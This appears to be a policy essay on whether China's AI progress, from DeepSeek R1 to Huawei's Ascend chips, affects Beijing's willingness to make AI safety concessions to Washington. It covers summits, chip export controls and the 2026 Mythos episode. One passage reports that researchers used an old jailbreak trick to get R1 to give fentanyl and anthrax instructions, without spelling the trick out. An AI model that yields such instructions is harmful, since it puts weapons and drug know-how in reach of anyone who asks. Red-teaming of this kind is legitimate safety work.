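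The official honours are harder to interpret. Premier Li Qiang invited Liang to a closed-door meeting with business leaders, but Hurel places the invitation before the world took notice of R1. Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, had attended a similar meeting a year earlier, when Baidu seemed the most likely Chinese rival to ChatGPT. The premier evidently wanted whoever was leading the AI industry to be there. Xi's invitation in February is better evidence. He received Liang with other entrepreneurs, including Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, whose companies had been among the main targets of a government crackdown on the technology industry.

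By Hurel's count, at least 13 city governments, ten state-owned energy companies and three state telecoms operators were soon using DeepSeek. Hospitals used it for advice on treatment plans, and officials used it in searches for missing people.

Some Chinese commentators did not share the triumphal mood. Wong, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, wrote that nobody should treat R1 as a Chinese victory or an American defeat, and that it showed how much both countries gained from sharing research. But he wrote in English for a Hong Kong newspaper, so few of the people celebrating are likely to have read him.

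Audience costs depend on what leaders have promised, so public celebration of DeepSeek is not enough to support the expectations argument. Beijing made its promise in 2017, in a national plan that set the goal of becoming a global leader in AI by 2030. R1 made that goal look attainable but did not add a new one. No Chinese official is known to have cited public pride in DeepSeek as a reason to reject a safety measure.

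Official pride did make the authorities more protective of AI researchers. According to the Carnegie Endowment, provincial authorities reportedly began screening investors before they could meet DeepSeek's managers, and told recruiters to leave its staff alone. Some employees reportedly had to surrender their passports because they knew things that might count as state secrets. Beijing also told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. A government that guards its engineers this closely will be reluctant to let them compare methods with Americans or to share test results on unreleased models. Progress can therefore raise Beijing's resistance regardless of public opinion, by giving it more to protect.

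### What Beijing signed and built in 2025

Three weeks after R1's release, governments met in Paris for the next summit in the series begun at Bletchley. China and about 60 other countries signed the closing declaration. CGTN's *Why won't U.S., UK sign AI pact despite criticism* (2025) highlighted the US and UK refusals. DW (2025) reported that Vice President JD Vance had warned the summit against "excessive regulation".

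The United States opposed the Paris summit statement, so Beijing could sign it without appearing to yield to Washington. The statement was also non-binding, as Table.Media's *AI summit in Paris* (2025) noted, and most of it concerned making AI open, inclusive and sustainable. Beijing could therefore appear more cooperative than Washington without conceding anything.

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) was launched in Paris. Its founders presented it as China's counterpart to the British and American safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) gives the fullest account, based on dozens of interviews. CnAISDA is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry. It represents China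 abroad and advises the government. Some of its members test models for dangerous abilities, but the association itself does not appear to, and it cannot impose requirements on Chinese developers.

R1 almost certainly did not cause the launch, because Chinese scientists had wanted a counterpart since Britain and the United States announced their institutes in late 2023. In June 2024 several of them said so publicly at a conference in Beijing, after a suggestion from the physicist Max Tegmark. By September, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences was showing the United Nations a slide with a name very similar to the one eventually used. Rumours of an official launch circulated for the rest of the year. China's new confidence may have helped the project get final approval, but the project began when China thought it was losing.

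Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister with close links to the association, told foreigners in Paris that China preferred a network to a single institute so that everyone could take part. In the same remarks, published by Tsinghua CISS as *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), she said American efforts to block Chinese technology had been "poisoning the atmosphere for cooperation". Yang Tao's delegation had complained of the same restrictions in Geneva, as had Xi in Lima. The complaint did not change after R1's release, perhaps because DeepSeek still needed American chips.

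Singer and colleagues had named the annual World AI Conference, held in Shanghai that July, as an early test of whether concrete commitments would follow. Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan there, three days after the White House published its own AI plan. The Chinese plan recommended risk testing, emergency responses and sharing information about threats. It addressed these recommendations to all countries and set no deadlines or obligations for China. Beijing also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai, which would give China a leading role in writing rules for others.

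In late December 2024, a few weeks before R1, a group of Chinese developers announced voluntary domestic safety commitments. Singer and Sheehan say these closely resemble the ones that Western companies and Zhipu made in Seoul. Regulators issued the first version of a national AI safety framework in September 2024 and a second a year later. Of the measures in the table below, only a rule on labelling AI-generated content was mandatory for companies.

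| Date | Step | What it bound China to | Did Washington ask for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Nothing new | No, Britain did |
| May 2024 | Geneva talks | One meeting | Yes, and Xi had agreed |
| September 2024 | First safety framework | Guidance for companies | No |
| November 2024 | Nuclear statement | A principle, without inspection | Yes |
| December 2024 | Company pledges | Voluntary promises by companies | No |
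| *January 2025* | *DeepSeek releases R1* | | |
| February 2025 | Paris declaration | Nothing new | No, it refused to sign |
| February 2025 | Launch of CnAISDA | Nothing | No, though foreign scientists had urged it |
| March 2025 | Labelling rules | Legal duties for companies from September | No |
| July 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan | Nothing | No |
| September 2025 | Second safety framework | Guidance for companies | No |

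Beijing kept issuing statements and setting up institutions after R1, which is mild evidence against the idea that success makes it less willing to make even gestures that commit it to little. But both of the steps that Washington had asked for came before R1. Supporters of the expectations argument could attribute this timing to a confident China that stopped listening, though the change of government in Washington explains it at least as well.

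### The cycle of confidence and control

Singer and Sheehan offer the most developed theory of how confidence affects Chinese AI policy, though it mostly concerns domestic regulation. They argue that when Beijing feels technologically weak, it treats AI as a source of economic growth and leaves companies fairly free. When it feels strong, it reasserts political control. Economic growth also encourages tighter control, because a government with a healthy economy can risk hurting its companies. They divide the period since 2017 into four eras.

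| Era | Confidence in Chinese AI | Economic growth | Treatment of AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go-Go, 2017 to early 2020 | Still catching up | About 6.5 percent a year | Subsidies and few rules |
| Crackdown, 2020 to late 2022 | High | 2.3 percent in 2020, 8.4 percent in 2021 | Fines, investigations, rules on algorithms and deepfakes |
| Catch-Up, late 2022 to early 2025 | Low after ChatGPT | 3.1 percent in 2022, 5.4 percent in 2023 | Softer rules |
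| Crossroads, from early 2025 | High after R1 | Weak | Mixed |

The best evidence comes from the change in late 2022. Chinese companies had dominated the world market for facial recognition, and many in the Party believed China had caught up with or passed America in AI. ChatGPT showed that China was behind in the kind of AI that now mattered. Washington restricted chip sales to China at about the same time, the property market was collapsing, and by June 2023 youth unemployment had reached 21.3 percent.

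In April 2023 the internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI that would have made companies guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data and output, which is impossible. Scholars objected in public, and Baidu and others lobbied in private. The final version in July was much milder. The economic planning agency signed it second, after the regulator, which is a sign of influence in the Chinese system. Beijing also put off its plans for a comprehensive AI law.

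Singer and Sheehan think 2025 was unusual because the two drivers of policy, confidence in Chinese AI and the state of the economy, diverged for the first time. R1 made Chinese AI look strong, but the economy stayed weak, and venture capital funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the first quarter compared with a year earlier. Technological confidence favoured more control while economic weakness favoured less, and Beijing's policy reflected both. It issued the labelling rules, planned a digital identity system that would give the state more user data, and tightened its control over DeepSeek. It also promoted AI throughout the economy under a campaign called AI+, and later set a target of 70 percent adoption within two years.

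The pattern is plausible, but growth fits the earlier eras less well than the paper suggests. China's economy was growing steadily during the Go-Go Era, when Beijing felt technologically behind and regulated lightly, so growth and technological confidence had arguably diverged once before. The crackdown began in 2020, the year of slowest growth in the table. That November, officials halted the stock market listing of Ant, the payments company linked to Alibaba. Xi's campaign against inequality and the Party's approaching centenary gave them other reasons to discipline rich companies. Technological confidence matches the four eras better than growth does, but the theory is still weakly tested, because only three eras are complete and the two researchers drew the boundaries afterwards.

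### Whether rules at home carry over abroad

During the Catch-Up Era, Beijing loosened its AI rules at home and became more active abroad, launching its own Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 and then taking part in meetings at Bletchley, Geneva and Lima. This is evidence against expecting a confident China to accept international limits, even if confidence leads it to regulate AI more tightly at home. The timing may be a coincidence, since governments had barely begun to negotiate about advanced AI before 2023, and an overconfident China in 2021 had few talks it could have refused to join. The period does at least show that tight domestic rules are not a precondition for talks.

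There is also good reason to expect no connection between strict domestic rules and willingness to accept international limits. When the Party regulates a Chinese company, it gains power and can relax the rule whenever it likes. An international limit would restrict the Party itself and give foreigners a say in judging whether it had complied. The same wish for control that produces strict domestic rules could make Beijing dislike international ones.

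Domestic rules could still make some concessions easier. The regulator's registry recorded 238 generative AI services in 2024, up from 64 in 2023, and their developers have to test them before release. Because Beijing already requires testing, it would need to change less to adopt common tests with another country. But the current tests mostly check whether a chatbot gives acceptable answers on politics. The China Media Project, a research group critical of Beijing, easily got R1 to give accurate instructions for producing fentanyl and anthrax, using a trick that had worked on ChatGPT three years before. Chinese regulation had evidently done little about the dangers that an agreement with Washington would cover.

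The China Media Project also found an official motive for the second safety framework. According to an expert commentary published with it, the framework should "gain international trust" and so help Chinese AI expand abroad. On this reasoning, safety rules serve Beijing's commercial interests, so they are poor evidence that it is willing to make concessions. But Beijing might therefore accept common tests quite readily if passing them helped its companies win customers.

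R1 probably did raise Beijing's resistance to limits on releasing models. Beijing had favoured open-source AI since its five-year plan of 2021, to speed up scientific development. R1 made it a source of national prestige, and local governments came to rely on free models they could adapt themselves. In Paris, Fu Ying defended open release as a way to find safety flaws early, and said that the secrecy of some large companies worried her more. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian AI scientist who shared the platform with her, agreed that openness helped people find problems but warned that criminals could misuse such models. At the Asia-Pacific summit in November 2025, Xi promised to deepen open-source cooperation with the world. The China Media Project concludes that he can no longer reverse course, which is probably too strong, since Beijing has abandoned declared policies before. But a limit on open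 release would have been harder for Beijing to accept by the end of 2025 than in 2024.

### A new American president on the same day

Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. Within hours he revoked Biden's main executive order on AI safety. Three weeks later Vice President Vance argued against regulation in Paris, and by June the administration had removed "safety" from the name of the American AI testing institute. For most of 2025, the US government therefore wanted very little from Beijing on AI safety. Washington made no known request that year that would show whether a confident China had become more or less willing to make safety concessions.

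Beijing did resist Washington on trade. Trump imposed tariffs of 10 percent on Chinese goods twelve days after R1's release, and China responded with tariffs on American coal, gas and farm machinery and opened an antitrust investigation of Google. By April, American tariffs had reached 145 percent and Chinese tariffs 125 percent. Hurel contrasts this response with 2018, when American trade bans caught the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei unprepared. In the autumn, Beijing restricted exports of the rare earths that chipmakers need.

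DeepSeek may have added to this defiance, but Beijing had better reasons for it. It had rewritten its trade laws since the first dispute, and it controlled minerals that American industry couldn't easily replace. Singer and Sheehan report that the Chinese public also strongly supported resisting what it saw as economic coercion, which is close to what the expectations argument predicts. But the pressure came from tariffs, and people may react quite differently to a proposal for AI rules that apply to both countries.

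Requests from third countries avoid part of this problem, because they didn't depend on who was in the White House. Britain asked China to sign a declaration in November 2023, when China considered itself far behind in AI, and France asked it to sign another in February 2025, when China was celebrating R1. It signed both. This is the closest thing to a controlled comparison in the period, and it suggests that R1 made little difference to Beijing's willingness to sign declarations that required nothing of it. But the two requests differed. At Bletchley, China had accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whereas the French organisers had shifted the summit's focus towards investment and public benefit.

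## Chinese-made AI chips and the idea of trading chips for safety

In Geneva, Lima and Paris, serving and retired Chinese officials complained about American technology restrictions when the subject was AI safety. If China could make enough of its own AI chips, it would have less reason to complain. Beijing might then judge safety measures on their merits, which should make agreement easier. But if it came to the talks mainly to get chips, it would have little reason to keep attending.

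To include chips in the worked example, let *C* be the value to Beijing of the chips Washington offers in return for a limit. Beijing then accepts if *R* + *C* ≥ *K* + *A*. In the earlier numbers, Beijing loses 10 from a limit during catch-up and gains 8 from removing a risk, so it would accept if the chips were worth 4. If Huawei could supply most of what China needs, the same chips might be worth only 1, and Beijing would refuse. But if Beijing loses 1 from an incident channel and gains 2, it would accept the channel without any chips. Domestic chips should therefore make it harder to trade chips for major concessions, without affecting minor ones that already benefit Beijing.

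### What Huawei can supply

Huawei, a telecoms company under American sanctions, makes the leading Chinese AI chips, called Ascend. Its main chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, has about 80 percent of the raw computing speed of Nvidia's H200 and two-thirds of its memory bandwidth, the rate at which data reach the processor. The H200 dates from 2024, and Nvidia's next generation was more than twice as fast. Huawei makes up some of the difference by wiring many chips together. Its 384-chip system beat Nvidia's 72-chip equivalent of the time but used about four times as much electricity.

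In September 2025, Huawei published a modest schedule, with two versions of the Ascend 950 planned for 2026, the 960 for late 2027 and the 970 for late 2028. By Huawei's own specifications, the 950 has about half the H200's speed in the 8-bit arithmetic that many newer models use. The 960 would be the first to match that speed, more than three years after the H200 went on sale.

Production capacity constrains Chinese AI chips more than design does. Huawei reportedly planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. SMIC, which manufactures them, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, and Washington has restricted sales of the fast memory that AI chips need. These limits explain McGuire's figure of 2 percent of American output.

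Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) reports that Chinese companies supplied more than 41 percent of the accelerators shipped in China in 2025. That sounds far better than the previous figure, but the two are compatible. The 41 percent is a share of the Chinese market, which export controls have kept small, and it counts a weak chip the same as a strong one. It also rises when imports fall. If imports halved and Chinese companies made no extra chips, their share would go from 41 to 58 percent.

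The Fudan article adds that DeepSeek V4 works on several Chinese chips, including Ascend. That helps with serving users, but running a finished model is easier than training a new one. Chinese companies also still rent American chips abroad, which they would be unlikely to do if Huawei could meet their needs. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, describes one supplier, Megaspeed International of Singapore, which sells them computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. American prosecutors are investigating whether Megaspeed also diverted Nvidia chips to China.

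### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 for China to stay within the 2023 US export limits. The chip has less than a sixth of the H200's computing speed. The US government has since changed its mind several times about which chips China may buy.

| Date | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Required licences for the H20, which stopped sales | |
| July and August 2025 | Allowed the H20 again, for 15 percent of the revenue | Questioned Nvidia about hidden back doors and discouraged purchases |
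| December 2025 | Trump announced H200 sales, for 25 percent | |
| January 2026 | Opened H200 licences to case-by-case review | |
| May 2026 | Approved about ten Chinese buyers | Had not approved the purchases, according to Trump |
| November 2026 | Restricted the rental of advanced chips abroad | Protested and threatened countermeasures |

The H20 ban kept Nvidia from delivering about $2.5 billion of the chips that quarter, and the company expected to lose up to $8 billion in the next. When Washington lifted the ban in July, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that China would get only America's fourth-best chip and that he wanted Chinese developers addicted to American technology. Chinese officials reportedly found this insulting, and regulators told companies to avoid the H20. Lutnick's remark can't fully explain their opposition, because Beijing had reportedly begun discouraging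 H20 purchases in September 2024, months before DeepSeek released R1.

The H200 was a much better offer, but it came with conditions. The January rule required certification that American buyers had enough chips, third-party testing in the United States, and checks on who would use the chips remotely, according to *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie. Washington also wanted a share of the revenue. The Fudan article says Chinese worries about tampering grew because the chips had to pass through the United States on their way to China.

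By May the Commerce Department had approved purchases by companies including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, each of which could buy up to 75,000 chips. Ten such buyers could have bought 750,000, more than Huawei's reported plan for the 910C for all of 2026, and each chip would have been faster than a 910C. But Nvidia had delivered none by late May, and Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the licensed chips were still not shipping in September.

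As he left Beijing on 15 May, Trump first told reporters that the subject "didn't come up", and that China had not approved the purchases because "they want to develop their own". He then said that it "did come up" and that "something could happen on that". The Fudan researchers object that blaming the buyer confuses effect with cause, since the American conditions helped make the chips unattractive.

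### Why Beijing turned the chips down

Trump's remark suggests Chinese confidence, but confidence in China's present chips would explain only Beijing's resistance to the H20. During a chip shortage, Beijing also resisted the H200, which was faster than anything Huawei made. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance had American approval to buy, so the reluctance probably came more from the government than from the companies.

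Industrial policy explains more. Every H200 in a Chinese data centre is potentially a lost sale for Huawei, and it keeps programmers on Nvidia's software, which makes switching harder later. A government building a domestic industry may therefore turn down good foreign chips and accept slower AI progress for a few years. This would also explain why Beijing declined H200s in May but protested in November when Washington restricted rentals, since rented chips relieve the shortage without filling China's own data centres with Nvidia hardware.

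The terms of sale probably mattered too. According to the Fudan article, Beijing could see accepting the revenue share and the American tests as recognising Washington's authority over supply chains. The article also predicts that China won't treat "conditional approval" as a substitute for fair market access. University research assistants wrote the article and don't speak for the government, but Xi made a similar complaint in Lima about suppression from a position of strength.

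Beijing may also have been bargaining. Four months after Chinese regulators discouraged H20 purchases, Washington offered a chip more than six times as fast, so refusing the H20 may have helped Beijing get a better offer. But Washington had a reason to improve the offer anyway, because Nvidia had lobbied hard for Chinese sales and China's share of the company's revenue had reportedly fallen from over 20 percent to about 5 percent. Beijing has held out since then without getting a better chip, and the controls got tighter in November.

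Industrial policy seems the best explanation, because it fits both refusals, the early pressure in 2024, and the protest over rentals. Offering H200s with no revenue share and no American inspection would help to test this. Beijing would accept if it objected mainly to the terms, but would still decline if it was protecting Huawei.

Beijing would hardly give up hundreds of thousands of chips to protect Huawei unless it expected the company to replace them eventually. If McGuire is right that this kind of confidence makes Beijing refuse limits on AI, the H200 episode is a bad sign for any agreement that would slow China down, even though nobody was discussing safety.

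### Chips for safety

In a chips-for-safety trade, Washington would loosen its export controls and Beijing would make safety commitments. Its opponents are easier to name than its supporters. Singer thinks Washington should reject such a deal in 2026, as it did in 2024, but doesn't say who proposed it. The Chinese delegates in Geneva came close to proposing such a trade when they raised export controls at a meeting about AI risk. The Fudan researchers also link the two, calling chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in AI dialogues.

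Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, objects that safety work needs people who want to solve the problem. He argues that making a model safe is a difficult and changing technical task, and that a government will do it badly if it does it as a "half-hearted concession" to a foreign country. If Chinese officials are interested only in such a concession, he thinks the Americans should walk away.

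He prefers what he calls "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces risks for its own reasons, the two compare testing methods, and any binding agreement is a bonus. He would give some of these methods away. If a technique made a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, he thinks Americans should probably want even their adversaries to use it.

McGuire's objection follows from the leverage argument, because a government that sold chips to get an agreement would be giving up its means of enforcing the agreement. China could also drop its safety commitments at any time and keep the chips already delivered.

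The idea has more merit than these objections suggest. Washington had already decided to sell the H200 and asked for money in return. It could have asked for a safety commitment for the same chips without further reducing its lead. Sheehan's objection also applies more to some concessions than to others. A laboratory that doesn't care about safety will probably test its models badly, but it can still obey a rule against publishing a model's weights, and anyone can check whether the weights are online.

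Another argument for a trade is that if Chinese chips improve, American ones will be worth less to Beijing each year, and Washington will get less in return for them. The Fudan article cites a Brookings report that found the controls could speed up China's efforts to build its own supply chain. McGuire would answer that the controls still hold China's output to a small fraction of America's, and the Huawei schedule partly supports him.

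Renting chips might solve part of the enforcement problem. If Chinese companies used American chips in data centres outside China, Washington could cut off their access when Beijing broke its commitments. But China would depend on a supplier that could end service at any time, and the Fudan researchers doubt that China would build critical computing infrastructure on those terms.

The biggest practical difficulty is how much Washington would have to offer. Beijing would not buy the H200, so it seems unlikely to accept a burdensome safety commitment in exchange for it. It might want Nvidia's newest chips, or the machines for making its own. The machines are more useful to a country building a chip industry, and they are a bigger loss for Washington, because an accelerator is outdated within a few years while a factory can keep making new ones. Domestic production could therefore change what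 Beijing asks for without making it settle for less.

Beijing would also have reason to doubt that Washington would keep its side of the bargain. The US government banned the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again three months later. Senators have since proposed letting Congress review licences for advanced chips, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said after the May summit that it would be "dumb" to sell cutting-edge technology to a country that could copy it and leap ahead.

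In September 2026 Beijing made a small safety concession without getting any chips for it. American and Chinese negotiators met in Manhattan to discuss AI and trade. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the talks had excluded controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, which Beijing had most consistently wanted to reopen. Days later, Trump and Xi agreed on a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. The confidence argument predicts this for a China that depends less on American chips. The agreement also fits a simpler explanation, that an incident channel requires so little of Beijing that it never needed chips in return.

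### Rare earths and the Busan truce

By then Beijing had another way to put pressure on Washington over its export controls. Rare earths are metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets, weapons and chipmaking equipment, and China refines about 90 percent of the world's supply. In April 2025, two days after Trump announced steep new tariffs, Beijing began requiring licences to export seven rare earths. In October it announced much broader controls that would have covered foreign products containing small amounts of Chinese material, and Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff in response.

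He and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed to a truce. China suspended the October controls for a year. Washington cut a tariff and suspended a new rule that extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls, set that suspension to end on 9 November 2026.

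The suspended American rule was an export control, so Beijing had won relief from the kind of restriction it complained about in Geneva. It got this by threatening to withhold minerals and did not have to promise anything about AI safety. A government that can get controls loosened this way has less need to offer safety commitments in exchange.

Rare earths also make it hard to isolate the effect of AI progress. The confidence argument relies on Beijing's strength, which need not come from AI. If Beijing was easier to deal with in 2026 than in 2024, the reason could be its success against American tariffs. A strong position in minerals could just as well have made it more willing to refuse the H200, since it had less to fear from annoying Washington.

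The dates only help a little in separating the effect of China's AI progress from that of its rare-earth leverage. The reported pressure against H20 purchases in September 2024 came before both R1 and the rare-earth controls, so neither was necessary for Beijing to discourage American chips. But R1 and the first rare-earth controls were less than three months apart, and most of the later AI diplomacy followed both. If the United States built its own rare-earth refineries while Chinese chips kept improving, Beijing would lose leverage in rare earths and gain strength in chips, and a change in its response to safety proposals would be easier to interpret.

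### The November 2026 chip curbs

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced American chips. Quartz (2026) reported that guidance in May had confirmed that Chinese-owned companies needed licences to buy such chips even outside China. Under the new rule, overseas data centres that serve companies from China and several other countries must identify their end users, and exporters need additional licences to sell chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

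The week before the rule, Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese businesswoman who once led Megaspeed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the Commerce Department of acting too late against the company. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China, so relations with Beijing may also affect when Washington tightens controls.

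Beijing objected the next day. A Foreign Ministry spokesman said the rule ran counter to the two sides' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). According to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, but only if Washington insisted on "going its own way", and said it hoped to settle the matter through consultation.

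The AI talks seem to have survived the first days of the dispute. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that on 10 November, before the rule, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Xi was still promoting AI cooperation on 18 November, two days after the rule, according to Stan's *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (2026). China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) noted that the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting promised more such cooperation. Beijing suspended the nuclear talks when Washington sold weapons to Taiwan in 2024, but this time it left the AI dialogue out of its threats.

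On 24 November 2026, Beijing also extended its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The suspension was due to end on 27 November and now runs until 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, called this "continued goodwill and flexibility" in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). But the first suspension lasted a year and the extension lasts only two months, so Beijing can soon threaten to reimpose the ban again.

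Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks Chinese officials blame the curbs on divisions inside the administration and want to keep Trump on their side to prevent more. If she is right, Beijing would have kept almost any dialogue going that week, especially as the host of a summit, so its restraint is weak evidence of how it views AI safety. Beijing may also want this dialogue as a way to learn how Americans test their models or, as McGuire suspects, to get technology.

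A pledge of more cooperation is also a weaker sign than a working session. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported a White House promise that the new dialogue would meet by November. The harder test may come in January. The trade truce, which the two presidents had already extended, expires on January 10, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), and the mineral suspension ends on January 27. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects Democrats in the new Congress to push for stricter chip controls that month.

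## The Mythos model and the agreement to talk, April to August 2026

DeepSeek's success and Huawei's chips had made China look stronger, but that changed suddenly in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company would not release it to the public. Just over five weeks later, Beijing agreed to an official dialogue on AI. Under the confidence argument, Beijing should instead have become warier of talks with the country ahead of it, because China had just fallen further behind.

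### What Anthropic announced

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, reports that Mythos had found thousands of serious security flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

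Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations so that they could fix their software before anyone else had a similar tool. Chinese companies got no access. Chinese readers learned of the danger from the same announcement in which Anthropic said that the United States and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI.

With Mythos included, the gap looked wider than CAISI's estimate of eight months, which compares only publicly released models. V4 Pro was weak at hacking even compared with public models. CAISI estimated that it scored 32 percent on a set of difficult security puzzles, while GPT-5.5 scored 71 percent.

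### From scepticism to alarm

Chinese state media were sceptical at first but later wrote of Mythos's "unprecedented cyber-attack capabilities", according to The Economist's *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* (2026). Chinese programmers and technology journalists were less sceptical. Many of them use Anthropic's models even though the company doesn't officially serve China, and ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* found that few loudly doubted Anthropic's claims. One security researcher told a Chinese outlet that, if the claims were true, half the people in the trade should jump into a river. The researcher admitted to exaggerating but expected models like Mythos to let unskilled criminals carry out serious attacks.

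These commentators were more suspicious of Anthropic's motives. Founder Park, a publication for entrepreneurs, imagined the company collecting "protection money" from firms that shared its values. It also pointed out that if American companies stop selling their best models, Chinese laboratories that trail them can no longer train on those models' answers, or even study how they solve problems. Catching up would then be harder just as the leader moved further ahead.

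China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC worried that Chinese security firms would have to find and fix software flaws without Mythos, even though Chinese banks, power companies and hospitals run much of the same software as American ones. This is partly right, though China still gets some of the benefit. Anyone can download fixes for open-source programs such as OpenBSD once their maintainers publish them, but China gets them later than Anthropic's partners and only for flaws that somebody else has chosen to fix.

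Chinese officials were worried too. At a closed-door meeting in Singapore, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic for access to Mythos, and the company refused. Telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, which relays a New York Times report, says American officials thought Beijing had almost certainly approved the request. In June, Washington ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from Mythos and from Fable, a version with added safeguards for general use. It later lifted the controls on Fable but still allowed only trusted American organizations to use Mythos. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*, which draws on Bloomberg reporting, says that by August Chinese officials feared Mythos could become an offensive weapon and resented being unable to get it even for ordinary purposes.

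Much of the Chinese response to this fear was self-help, not the bargaining that would follow from the leverage argument. Zhou Hongyi, who founded the security company 360, said China needed its own Mythos. A Chinese security firm soon claimed to be finding flaws on nearly the same scale as Mythos, according to OODA Loop's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm’s AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos*. The authorities told Chinese users to uninstall Anthropic's products, citing security flaws that they said allowed American surveillance. No Chinese official is known to have offered a limit on Chinese models in exchange for a limit on Mythos.

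### What the two presidents agreed in May

Trump and Xi met in Beijing on 14 and 15 May. On the first day, Bessent said in a television interview that the two countries would "set up a protocol" of best practices to keep the most powerful models out of the hands of non-state actors, CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026) reported. The Chinese account was vaguer. On 19 May a Foreign Ministry spokesman, answering a question, said the leaders had constructive exchanges on AI and agreed to a dialogue between the two governments. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) doesn't record him mentioning a protocol or non-state actors.

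Neither government's written account of the summit explicitly mentioned the competition over technology, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) reported that the governments had announced few details of the dialogue two months after the summit. In NonZero's *The coming US-China rapprochement*, the journalist Robert Wright wrote that he understood the dialogue would deal, at least at first, only with the kind of hacking risk that Mythos had exposed. Officials did not hold the first session until September. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) had asked whether the summit could move from a "procedural breakthrough" to practical cooperation, but the summit produced another procedural step.

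The dialogue was easy for Beijing to defend at home. The Foreign Ministry spokesman described China and the United States as the "two leading AI powers", and The Asia Group's *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* (2026) points out that the White House adopted Xi's phrase for the relationship, "constructive strategic stability". As in Lima in 2024, Beijing got the appearance of equality from a summit while its best models were still behind. This weakens the link between status and capability that the confidence argument depends on.

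### "Because we are in the lead"

Bessent said the United States could have "wholesome discussions" with China on AI "because we are in the lead", and that he doubted the same discussions would be happening if China were as far ahead. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, took him to mean that Beijing wanted to talk because of the American lead. He could also have meant that Washington was willing to talk because it felt safe, which would explain American behaviour but not Chinese resistance. Bessent also said the Americans would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the rules and then roll them out to the world, which is close to what Beijing says it will not accept.

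As an account of why Beijing agreed, the claim has a problem with dates, because Beijing had agreed to similar things before.

| Date | How far behind China seemed | What Beijing agreed to |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Two to three years, in Zhang Yaqin's estimate | Official AI talks, held in Geneva |
| October 2025 | Months | To "work together" on AI, at Busan |
| May 2026 | Eight months, not counting Mythos | A new official dialogue |

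Beijing agreed to engage with Washington on AI when it was years behind, when it had nearly caught up, and again just after Mythos. The United States was ahead each time, so its lead can't explain why a dialogue began in 2026 and not in 2025. If a wide lead made talks productive, the Geneva meeting, held when the lead was widest, should have gone better than anything since.

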